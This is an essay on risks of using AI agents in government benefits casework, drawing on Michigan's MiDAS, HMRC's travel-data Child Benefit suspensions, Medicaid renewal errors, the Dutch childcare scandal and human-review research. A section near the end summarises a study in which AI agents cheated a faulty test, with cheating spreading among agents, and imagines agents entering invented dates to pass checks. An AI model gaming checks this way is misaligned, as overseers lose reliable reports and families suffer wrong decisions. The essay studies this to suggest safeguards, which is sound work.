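An agent can probably see what a decision depends on when it leaves traces in text, data or code. In Michigan, each judge saw one case at a time, but a model reading all the appeal decisions in the summer of 2014 could have picked out the repeated references to missing and unreadable records. A model with access to ATLAS's code might have found the rule about future dates before it affected any notice. An agent might also spot that a benefits office uses an obsolete "transferred" code for families who still live at the same address.

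Sometimes a simple count would be enough to show that records are incomplete. From September 2018, AAMVA, the association that runs the interstate messaging, sent states a weekly list of notices that their systems had accepted but not posted to a driver's record in time. The Joint Committee found no sign that anyone in Massachusetts had discussed the importance of this list. An agent could check such a list consistently every week, but so could an ordinary program that sends an alert.

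After the crash, the registry looked for missing records by comparing 5,224,126 driver records with the national register (Tesler, 2019, *Review of State-to-State Communications and Other Related Actions Underway*). A first search by name and birth date found possible matches for 166,317 drivers. Staff narrowed these to 4,724 with potentially serious open offences. Of those, 1,686 also matched on Social Security number, and the other 3,038 needed more checking because that number was missing. By mid-August the exercise had led to 869 suspensions.

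Narrowing the results mattered as much as the search, because an agent that suspended everyone in the first group would have taken licences from a great many people who shared a name and birthday with someone else. By June 2020 the registry planned to repeat the comparison regularly and had put one unit in charge of out-of-state notices, according to MassDOT's *RMV Year In Review* (2020).

An AI agent is much less likely to detect dependencies that leave no trace in the data. No database recorded what was in the mail bins. An agent could have noticed that out-of-state paper notices stopped appearing in drivers' files around March 2018 and asked why, but someone would still have had to go to the records room to find out. A colleague's habit of phoning claimants before closing their cases is even harder to detect, because a call that prevents a mistake may leave only a normal-looking file.

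An agent may also see a trace without understanding it. The consultant who looked at ATLAS's reports was a former director of one of the units involved, and he still thought the crucial queue might need no action. An agent may well make the same judgment, particularly if 99% of the queue really is harmless. Better detection would not have helped in Michigan, where the agency knew about the missing documents from its own consultant and kept the system running.

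### Why a perfect copy of old code may still be wrong

Some hidden dependencies are in the code itself, where AI has changed what is practical. Agents can now rewrite very large programs in weeks or months. They can also write proofs about code, and other software checks each step of those proofs. Government use is less advanced, and the IRS has retired two of its AI tools for legacy code.

A machine-checked proof could be very useful in a system like the IRS's, where tests can miss rarely used paths through the code. A proof that the new program always gives the same result as the old one would cover every path, provided its assumptions about the machine and the data hold.

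A proof that the new program faithfully translates the old one establishes that both give the same result for any facts on file. That result is lawful only if the old program applied the law correctly to those facts. A perfect translation of the faulty Medicaid calculation that Farrell's team found would have kept tripling people's incomes.

To prove that code matches the law, someone first has to write the law in a form that a computer can check. That is feasible for an income limit or a filing deadline, but much harder for a word like "intentionally", which in Michigan required a judgment about what the claimant knew and meant. Programmers had MiDAS use a missing questionnaire in place of that judgment. A proof could have confirmed that MiDAS followed their rule every time, even though the rule left out the judgment the law required.

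The facts on file can also differ from the actual facts. Even if Q applies the law exactly, its input x does not include the fax in the archive. Proofs about code don't show that a data move preserved every record, so an agency also has to compare the old and new data, and keep the old system readable until it has settled disputes about old cases. In Michigan in 2015, a supervisor returned one appeal to the agency because nobody could recreate the original decision from the previous system.

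Proofs might do more good if agencies used them to check narrower requirements. An agency could require proof that the program cannot reach a fraud finding unless the file shows that the claimant received the question and that an official recorded a reason for finding intent. MiDAS would have failed that check before launch. The proof would depend on truthful entries in the file, but it would rule out the worst mistake in the design without anyone having to translate the whole unemployment statute into logic.

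### What would settle the question

An agency can measure whether agents would repeat Michigan's mistake. Propel's trial of consumer agents is a start, but it tested how they filled in applications, not how they handled missing records.

A better test would use 1,000 closed cases in which the agency knows what happened. In 500 of them, testers would hide an important document by recreating the ways documents really go missing: a separate archive, a misspelt name, a stalled queue or a failed conversion. In the other 500, the document would never have existed. The agent, caseworkers and the existing software would each work through all 1,000 cases without being told which were which.

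The test needs to measure at least three things: how often the agent concludes that a hidden document doesn't exist, how often it asks for a document that never existed, and how many final decisions are wrong, and against whom. The second measure is needed because an agent that queried everything would score perfectly on the first but overwhelm the office with letters. An agent that caught 95% of the hidden documents would be a great improvement on MiDAS, but it might still do worse than a caseworker who knows that faxes go to FileNet.

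Testers can only hide documents in ways they have thought of. To find other ways documents go missing, the agency would also have to follow a random sample of live cases by hand, from the envelope, fax or electronic notice to the decision. It should contact the people concerned by a route other than the address on file, and ask what they sent and when. If this keeps turning up kinds of gap that the test left out, a good test score is a poor guide to how the agent will do on real cases, and the agency should not yet let an empty search count against anyone.

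## Can errors be stopped before they spread?

A missing fax harms one person, but a wrong rule or a poor data source can affect everyone whose case depends on it, and other agencies may then act on the result. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), relied on incomplete flight records and stopped Child Benefit for more than 14,000 families who were entitled to it. In 2023, systems in 29 US states and Washington, D.C. cut off health coverage for people who still qualified, many of them children, because of a single misreading of the rules. Officials fixed most of this within months, but families had already gone without money or coverage.

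### How flight records stopped Child Benefit

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it and have to tell HMRC, which may otherwise have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25 because of fraud and error, or 2% of what it spent on the benefit. In 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits British government departments for Parliament, published *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, an investigation of HMRC's attempt to find claimants who had left the country.

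The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, holds details that airlines collect from passengers before they travel. A person who cancels a trip at the last minute may still appear to have left, and someone who flies out and comes home by ferry may appear never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could be a starting point for enquiries but could not alone establish where anyone lived.

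In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers report wages and deduct tax, and removed 527 people who still seemed to work in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 straight away and wrote to them asking for proof of residence. It eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible.

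So the pilot suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants even with the payroll check in place. HMRC still had reasons to expand it. The 61% hit rate was higher than the 50% for its other Child Benefit enquiries, and HMRC expected to save about £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually asks for at least £3. HMRC had assessed the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, which draws on documents released under freedom of information law.

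### What changed before the 2025 rollout

HMRC had planned to use staff experienced in checking tax credits, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check took judgment, because a company pension or an international employer can make someone abroad look like a worker in the UK, and HMRC thought it too complicated for the temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the check from the start of the process to the end, after payments had stopped. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, said the aim was to "streamline" the process, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The explanation HMRC gave the National Audit Office is more informative, because it shows that HMRC gave up a safeguard for lack of staff to operate it.

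No single senior official was in charge of the project, and nobody formally assessed how moving the check would affect claimants. Two other changes made things worse. HMRC sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some enquiries were about absences before the child was born.

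From August to October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, each beginning with a suspension. Staff made every suspension by hand, but the travel data determined whom they looked at. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would go without about £360 during an eight-week suspension.

### How HMRC noticed

HMRC began with a few hundred enquiries a week. By mid-September it had opened about 2,000 and, judging by the National Audit Office's weekly figures, closed only about 240. It then increased to more than 5,000 a week without knowing how most of the early cases would turn out.

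Calls from claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October, and around then HMRC realised it had to act. It had no direct measure of how claimants were faring, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen. The project was growing fastest just as the problem became clear, with about two-fifths of all the enquiries beginning in the weeks of 13 and 20 October.

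The Detail reports that HMRC held weekly meetings to spot problems and halt the project if necessary, but changed nothing until The Detail and The Guardian wrote about affected families. One Belfast woman had lost her payments after flying home from Italy via Dublin. Another woman had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

Northern Ireland did especially badly because many people there fly from Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reported that HMRC had investigated 826 claimants there and found 744 of them (90%) eligible. A senior colleague had told the committee that the pilot probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But if close to 90% of those people were also eligible, a simple breakdown by region would have shown it.

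At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases, restored 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November, and let other claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK. In March 2026 it resumed, opening 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC had returned the payroll check to the start of the process and excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, and the Home Office had added ferry and rail records. HMRC now gives people a month to reply before suspending payments.

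Marks wrote that by 27 July HMRC had closed about 650 of the new enquiries and almost half of those claimants were ineligible, so about half of the people it contacts are still eligible. After a wrong match, they now have to complete some paperwork, whereas in 2025 they lost their payments. Asking claimants before suspending payments probably protects more families than the better matching does, because the pilot's careful payroll check still left 1,411 eligible people without payments. The new process doesn't protect someone who never receives the letter, which was also a problem in Michigan.

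### How many families were wrongly suspended

Early counts made the project look much worse than the final ones do. More than 17,000 of the suspended families were claiming legitimately and only 1,019 incorrectly, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The National Audit Office later put the ineligible share at 38%, or 9,010 families. All these figures come from HMRC.

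| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025, as first reported | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| 31 December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| 31 December 2025, as corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

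The ineligible total of 1,019 was a month older than the 17,000 figure and belongs with the November count in The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*. The mismatch made little difference, since the total had reached only 1,109 by the end of December.

Timing matters much more, because HMRC could clear a claimant as soon as it found a payslip or took a phone call but had to wait before deciding against someone who didn't reply. The ineligible total therefore rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. HMRC had also counted some cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter from Marks. That helps explain why the corrected December total of eligible families is over 4,000 lower than the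 original.

The pilot's hit rate was 61% of the people HMRC suspended, but 54% of all the matches it investigated, including those the payroll check removed. The 54% is the fair comparison with the rollout's 38%. HMRC attributes the drop to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some people counted as eligible may therefore not have been.

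The number of ineligible families is uncertain too. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that HMRC treated people who hadn't answered its calls or letters as having left the country. Silence is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because a parent living in Britain is likely to notice when the payments stop, but it isn't proof. In the pilot, about 14% of the cases that HMRC had judged ineligible were overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. A reasonable estimate is that 60% of the suspended families were eligible, give or take a few points.

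The National Audit Office's summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments without warning. That seems to leave out the 5,327 whom HMRC had also suspended before the later payroll check cleared them.

### How a match can be 99% accurate and mostly wrong

Even a good match will flag many innocent people if it searches a large population for something rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of the 6.9 million claimants live abroad, and a match catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag about 31,000 people correctly and about 34,000 wrongly.

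| Where the claimants live | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 34,500 | 31,050 |
| In the UK | 6,865,500 | about 34,330 |
| Total | 6,900,000 | about 65,400 |

Only 47% of the flags are correct. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the match as over 99% accurate, because it gives the right answer for that share of claimants. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because, for every person who should be flagged, there are about 200 in the UK who should not.

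Small changes in the error rate therefore have a large effect on the share of flags that are correct. If the match wrongly flagged 1% of the people in the UK instead of 0.5%, only 31% of its flags would be correct. A second check also helps. Suppose a payroll search clears 60% of the people wrongly flagged at the 0.5% rate, and mistakenly clears 2% of those who really are abroad. The share of correct flags would rise to 69%, but nearly 14,000 people in the UK would still be wrongly flagged.

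HMRC's pilot had a similar pattern. The 1,938 eligible people it matched were about 1% of the 200,000 in the sample, but 46% of the matches it investigated. An agent working through such a list needs this information, because it would otherwise treat each person as a probable emigrant.

### The same Medicaid mistake in 30 places

HMRC ran one project with one set of data, but the 2023 Medicaid error appeared in many separate systems at once. It affected the automatic renewals that Farrell's team helped to fix.

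Suppose a mother's pay has risen above the limit for adults, but her son still qualifies because the limit for children is higher. Federal rules require the state to assess them separately and renew the son. The faulty systems assessed the household as a whole, so when the mother no longer qualified, they renewed neither of them and sent a form asking about both. If the family didn't return the form, both lost coverage, even though the state already had everything it needed to renew the son.

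On 30 August 2023, CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, told states it believed a number of their systems were "programmed incorrectly" (CMS, 2023). By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had acknowledged the problem, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 children and other people were due to regain coverage.

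The count relied on states' own reviews. Texas and Florida told CMS that they were assessing people individually, while Georgia admitted the error but was still working out its scale, according to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023).

The most likely reason so many systems had the same fault is that they were built around households. A family often applies on one form, and the state adds up the family's income and sends one renewal letter. A programmer working from that paperwork might give the whole household a single status of "renew" or "don't renew". Shared contractors may have carried the mistake between states, but even Deloitte, with contracts in 25 states, can't account for all 29.

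The fault could also go unnoticed for years. During the pandemic, states mostly stopped ending people's coverage, so nobody lost their insurance when an automatic renewal failed. When states resumed terminations in 2023, the fault began to affect families everywhere within a few months.

This case gives some support to Caputo's argument that shared systems are easier to repair. Once CMS understood the mistake, it could describe the problem to every state in one letter, and 30 governments confirmed it within about three weeks. Maryland paused terminations over paperwork and restored coverage for 5,153 children who might have been affected, backdating it for those dropped in May, June or July, according to Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023). Fixing the software took longer, and America's Essential Hospitals reported that a CMS official said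 states might need several months. Backdated coverage can pay old medical bills, but it doesn't make up for care that children missed because their parents thought they had no insurance and cancelled appointments.

### Where a wrong entry goes next

The harm often continues after the first decision. When HMRC ends someone's entitlement, it also works out how much of their past payments they must repay, and some families told reporters they had received repayment demands. Wrong findings also became debts in Michigan and under Australia's Robodebt scheme.

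Suppose the wage file makes it look as if the cleaner earned too much last summer. The error can spread even if every program works as its designers intended. The benefits agency records an overpayment of $1,800, and overnight the collection system creates a debt from that record. The tax agency receives a list of debtors and takes the money out of her refund. A housing programme then checks her name, finds an unpaid government debt, and puts her application on hold.

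In the spring she wins her appeal, and an official corrects her income. The $1,800 debt may well remain, because the collection system saved the figure as its own record and may check only for new overpayments, not for changes to old ones. The tax agency has already sent her refund to the benefits agency. The housing programme is working from last autumn's file, which cannot show that an entry was later withdrawn. To undo the damage, an official has to know everywhere the figure went, notify each recipient and check that each has acted. This is difficult when dozens of outside applications connect to one agency, as in North Carolina.

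HMRC has the reverse problem. It can clear a family in its own records, but the Home Office data will still lack the return flight, so the next match may flag the family again. HMRC is considering a search over a longer period to find more people who have left, which Marks says would include steps to prevent repeat investigations. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most other British benefits, is also considering using travel data, according to the National Audit Office. Unless HMRC passes on the names of people it has cleared, that department could investigate the same families.

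An agency can reduce this risk by recording who received each piece of data and sending corrections to all of them. This record is more necessary when the agency uses agents, because they may copy a figure into notes, letters and summaries that no fixed interface tracks.

### Many copies of one agent

An agency might run 500 agents at once to process renewals. They would work on different cases but would usually be copies of one model, with the same instructions and tools. If the model interprets something incorrectly, all 500 are likely to make the same error.

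Suppose an employer with 2,000 staff on benefits prints the year's total pay where most payslips show the month's. If 5 of an agency's 100 caseworkers misread it and the cases are spread evenly, 100 families get the wrong result. The other 1,900 get the right one, and the difference gives someone a reason to investigate. If an AI agent misreads the payslip every time, all 2,000 families get the wrong result, and an auditor comparing similar cases would see no inconsistency.

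The same problem weakens Caputo's idea of a second AI to check every decision. The share of all decisions that are wrong and get through is the first agent's error rate multiplied by the chance that the checker misses one of its errors. Suppose the first agent gets 5% of a million cases wrong. If the checker independently misses 5% of those errors, 2,500 wrong decisions get through. If the checker is a copy of the first agent and shares every misunderstanding, all 50,000 get through. Real checkers will fall somewhere in between.

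Using a different company's model as the checker should help, but separately built systems can still make the same mistake. Dozens of state Medicaid systems contained the same error, probably because their programmers had worked from similar forms and habits. Models trained on much of the same text could also misread a rule in the same way. A payroll check protects against this better than having a second model review the travel data, because it uses different evidence.

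### Agents that copy each other's shortcuts

Agents can also pick up bad practice from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

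In the main series of experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each other's work. Among agents who could see a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

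Vaid also put one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. In the team experiments, 20% of agents cheated when a warning came before the system had accepted a cheat, compared with 82% when it came afterwards.

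Benefits systems have similar automatic checks. Suppose the renewal program won't accept a case without the date a job ended. An agent that can't find the cleaner's date might enter the last day of the quarter, which the program would accept. If other agents can see that case marked "accepted", they may start doing the same. Thousands of files would then contain invented dates that pass every validity check.

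This may not happen everywhere. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the experimenter planted the first cheat. Agents in the networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem. The model matters too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an agency can't rely on a ranking from someone else's tests.

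The results suggest some precautions. An agency could keep agents from seeing each other's cases unless they need to, and mark work as accepted only after a check the agents can't see. It could also start a new agent for each case. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then took on a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% among agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat.

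### What agents could catch

The British case also provides a good argument for using agents. HMRC moved the payroll check because it took judgment and experienced staff weren't available. An agent could probably have done much of that work by looking up each claimant's pay, considering the gaps and the type of employer, and removing people who clearly still worked in the UK from the list of people to question. If it could only take people off the list, a mistake would usually mean that HMRC failed to question someone who had left, which would cost money but wouldn't take away a family's income.

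Agents might also notice a pattern sooner than managers do. In the project's first five weeks, HMRC opened about 1,500 enquiries and took nearly 300 calls about the project. If callers were mentioning Dublin or cancelled flights, an agent reading the call notes could have grouped those calls and alerted someone before the project grew. It could also have flagged that HMRC was questioning parents about trips they took before their child was born. A weekly table of outcomes by region would have shown some of these problems too, at lower cost.

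Software can also reverse an error about as fast as the error spread. HMRC restored 5,327 payments within a few weeks of deciding to rerun the payroll check. In Medicaid, an agent could search closed cases for children who were eligible even though their parents earned too much to qualify, and draft a list of them for the state to reinstate. It could also trace the cleaner's $1,800 through the other systems if it had access and the agencies had kept the necessary records.

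But detecting a problem doesn't stop it, as Michigan's ignored warnings showed. HMRC opened over 5,000 enquiries in the week after it realised something was wrong. An agent's warning would have helped only if someone had a duty to act on it, or if the agent could pause new suspensions itself. A pause is a fairly safe power to give an agent, since staff can lift it and the main drawback is that some wrong payments continue a little longer.

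### What an agency would need to measure

It is unclear whether agents are better than today's staff and software at stopping errors from spreading, partly because agencies don't record the data needed to find out. HMRC, for example, could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore a payment. For any serious error, an agency should record when the first wrong decision took effect, when someone first reported a problem, when the wrong decisions stopped, and when the last affected system received the correction. It should also record how many people were affected at each point.

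An agency could collect such data before a disaster by planting faults in a test copy of its system, including a household rule like the Medicaid one, a travel search that goes back too far and a misleading payslip. Caseworkers, existing software and teams of agents would then process the same cases. If the agents reported a problem after 50 wrong decisions and the existing process did so only after 5,000, that would be strong evidence for using them. If the agents processed every case without reporting a problem, that would be a reason to keep them away from adverse actions.

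The test should measure how often a checking agent misses the mistakes of the agent it checks, because this can't be inferred from the checker's accuracy on ordinary cases. It should also repeat Vaid's experiment with casework instead of code, to see whether agents copy an invented date as readily as they copied a programming trick. Testers could also correct 100 records and check every connected system for the old figures a month later. If any remain, the agency can't yet treat an agent's changes to those records as reversible.

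## Does human review catch the errors?

Agencies that use AI in casework often promise that an official will check the result. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. Officials do catch some errors. But in Michigan, thousands of unemployment cases ended in wrong fraud findings even though investigators had handled them, and Dutch officials and judges upheld ruinous demands on parents over small paperwork mistakes.

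### Michigan's cases with and without an investigator

MiDAS decided most of its fraud cases automatically but passed some to an investigator. The state later re-examined both kinds, which allows a rough comparison. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results from August 2017.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed |
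|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

By May 2017, 14,454 of the staff-handled cases were done, and 47.5% of those had been reversed. The final rate of 44% is about half the rate for software alone, so involving staff probably helped. Still, nearly 10,000 accusations of fraud were wrong after an investigator had dealt with them.

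The agency's May report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding was based on wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. An investigator who started from those averages would have made the same mistake as the software. Averaging was also the agency's normal practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator could follow the rules carefully and still accuse an innocent person.

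Other errors were easier to catch. In 5% of the reversals, the agency had not overpaid the claimant at all. In another 15%, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file.

The figures don't show that investigators would have prevented about 16,000 wrong findings if they had handled the automated cases too, because the two groups differed in more than whether an investigator was involved. The staff-handled cases also included contact with the claimant, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Many of the automated findings came from the rule that treated silence as fraud. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who answered the agency's questions rather than how well investigators judged the answers.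 The cases that MiDAS passed to staff may also have been stronger or weaker to begin with.

The agency said most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. It also reversed the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of the people in those cases may have been working while they claimed, though the agency had no proof.

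### How Dutch parents came to owe everything

The Dutch tax office used a self-learning risk model to choose which childcare allowance applications officials would check by hand. The model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that nobody told the officials why an application had scored highly. Other families came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency.

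An official who knows only that a case is "high risk" can't test the reason for the suspicion. She can only look for something wrong, and a year of childcare contracts, invoices and bank statements will often contain a missing signature or a payment that doesn't add up, which makes the score seem right.

These small faults became disastrous because, under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance. If a family spent €12,000 on childcare, received €10,000 towards it, and couldn't document €10 of the spending, a proportionate correction would be about €8, but the tax office would demand the full €10,000. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, used similar figures in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). He said the law had not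 required the tax office to do this, so the courts had not been required to approve it.

But the courts did approve the approach. A 2024 inquiry criticised the Council of State, the highest administrative court, for continuing to accept it after its disastrous consequences were known, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The court changed course in October 2019, according to *Unprecedented injustice*, the Dutch House of Representatives' report of an earlier parliamentary inquiry. The court apologised to parents in 2021.

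By then, thousands of parents had been branded fraudsters over minor paperwork mistakes, as the legal scholar De Visser describes, and the government had fallen. The Venice Commission (2021), a European body of constitutional experts, called the failures "serious and systemic" and found they involved all branches of government. It also thought the country's legal safeguards had eventually worked.

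A better-informed official could have challenged the model's choice of cases. But once she found a real €10 discrepancy, she could have done little to help without the power to ask for €8 instead of €10,000. In both countries, people were checking whether a case fitted the agency's rule, but the rule itself was the larger problem.

### Do people simply follow the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The results of experiments with officials are more complicated than the term suggests.

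In a set of Dutch experiments, people assessed a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Researchers call this selective adherence. It did not appear in a third experiment, conducted with civil servants soon after the childcare scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

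*‘Just like I thought’* tested a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system with Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation had no effect on their trust. Officers like these might well correct a faulty recommendation that struck them as odd, but they would be much less likely to question one that confirmed a prejudice, as a risk score for a foreign parent could easily do.

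Newer experiments use language models. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

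Caseworkers on their own got 49% of the answers right. With a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, they got 76% right. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the score to 57%.

The averages don't show that wrong suggestions led people to abandon answers they would probably have got right alone. On the easiest questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. That comparison used only four questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on harder questions.

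Caseworkers also rejected good advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions even when their chatbot was always right. They couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, as the correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality.

These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. Government eligibility workers have more training in food assistance and might do better. But the participants only had to answer questions, and 37% of them still failed an attention check. A reviewer near the end of a long queue of cases may be no more attentive.

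In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 72 two-option questions before and after consulting a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. The model's wrong answers also swayed people, though only about half as much as its right ones.

Adding a human reviewer can make the combined result less accurate than the AI alone. That matters less in benefits work if the reviewer can only block adverse actions. Suppose an agent proposes to stop 1,000 payments and is right about 950 of them. A reviewer blocks 30 of the 50 wrong stops and 95 of the 950 right ones. Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%, but 30 families keep money they are entitled to, and the agency can investigate the other 95 cases further, with some overpayment in the meantime.

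### Can a review requirement make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The requirement then gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a questionable tool because an official will sign off on its decisions, and the official can be blamed when one goes wrong.

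Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

Some evidence about human judgment is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Workers who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than workers without one. The disparities were also smaller than the algorithm would have produced by itself, though this comparison relies on an estimate because the algorithm never made the decisions alone. The result is more relevant than one from a quiz because experienced workers were making real decisions, but it doesn't show how often they caught individual mistakes.

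Another reply to Green is that approval in advance can't replace a check on each case. A public hearing might expose a rule that treats a failure to respond as fraud, but it won't find the cleaner's missing letter. Hearings also don't always stop a bad tool. Arkansas held five on its home-care algorithm and then readopted it.

These replies don't defeat Green's main point about the burden of proof. Michigan could have truthfully told a legislator in 2014 that investigators were handling thousands of its fraud cases, and that would have sounded like a safeguard. A count of the wrong findings those investigators had stopped would have been far more useful.

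### What a reviewer needs

Independent evidence is probably the most important condition. If an agent misreads the cleaner's payslip and writes a summary saying she earns too much, a reviewer who reads only the summary will agree. The reviewer needs the payslip itself, and preferably a second source such as a call to the employer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. That would take longer but would protect against the problem in the Los Angeles experiment, where people gave up correct answers after seeing wrong ones.

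A reviewer also has to be free to disagree. In most systems, a reviewer can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes requiring reasons for agreement as well. Because those reasons can become boilerplate, it also recommends auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. Reviewers also need the authority to choose a suitable remedy. In the Dutch case, officials could do little because their only choices were to ignore a small fault or take back the whole allowance.

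Feedback is the condition agencies can most easily overlook. The Los Angeles caseworkers had no idea how good their chatbot was, because the test gave them no feedback. A reviewer who approves a wrongful stop in March may never hear that a judge reversed it in September. An agency could send each reviewer the outcomes of their appealed cases. It could also put cases with known errors into the normal queue and count how many each team catches. Without these planted errors, the agency cannot tell whether reviewers approve 99% of an agent's proposals because the agent is excellent or because they aren't checking.

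Even competent, well-informed reviewers can't correct a case that never reaches them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) bases this point on a small exploratory experiment with one AI model, in which the set-up affected which outputs went to a person. The experiment did not test how well people reviewed those outputs.

### How many minutes does each case get?

Time pressure limits human review. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was talking about accounts that Google's software had flagged, but reviewers in a benefits office face similar pressure.

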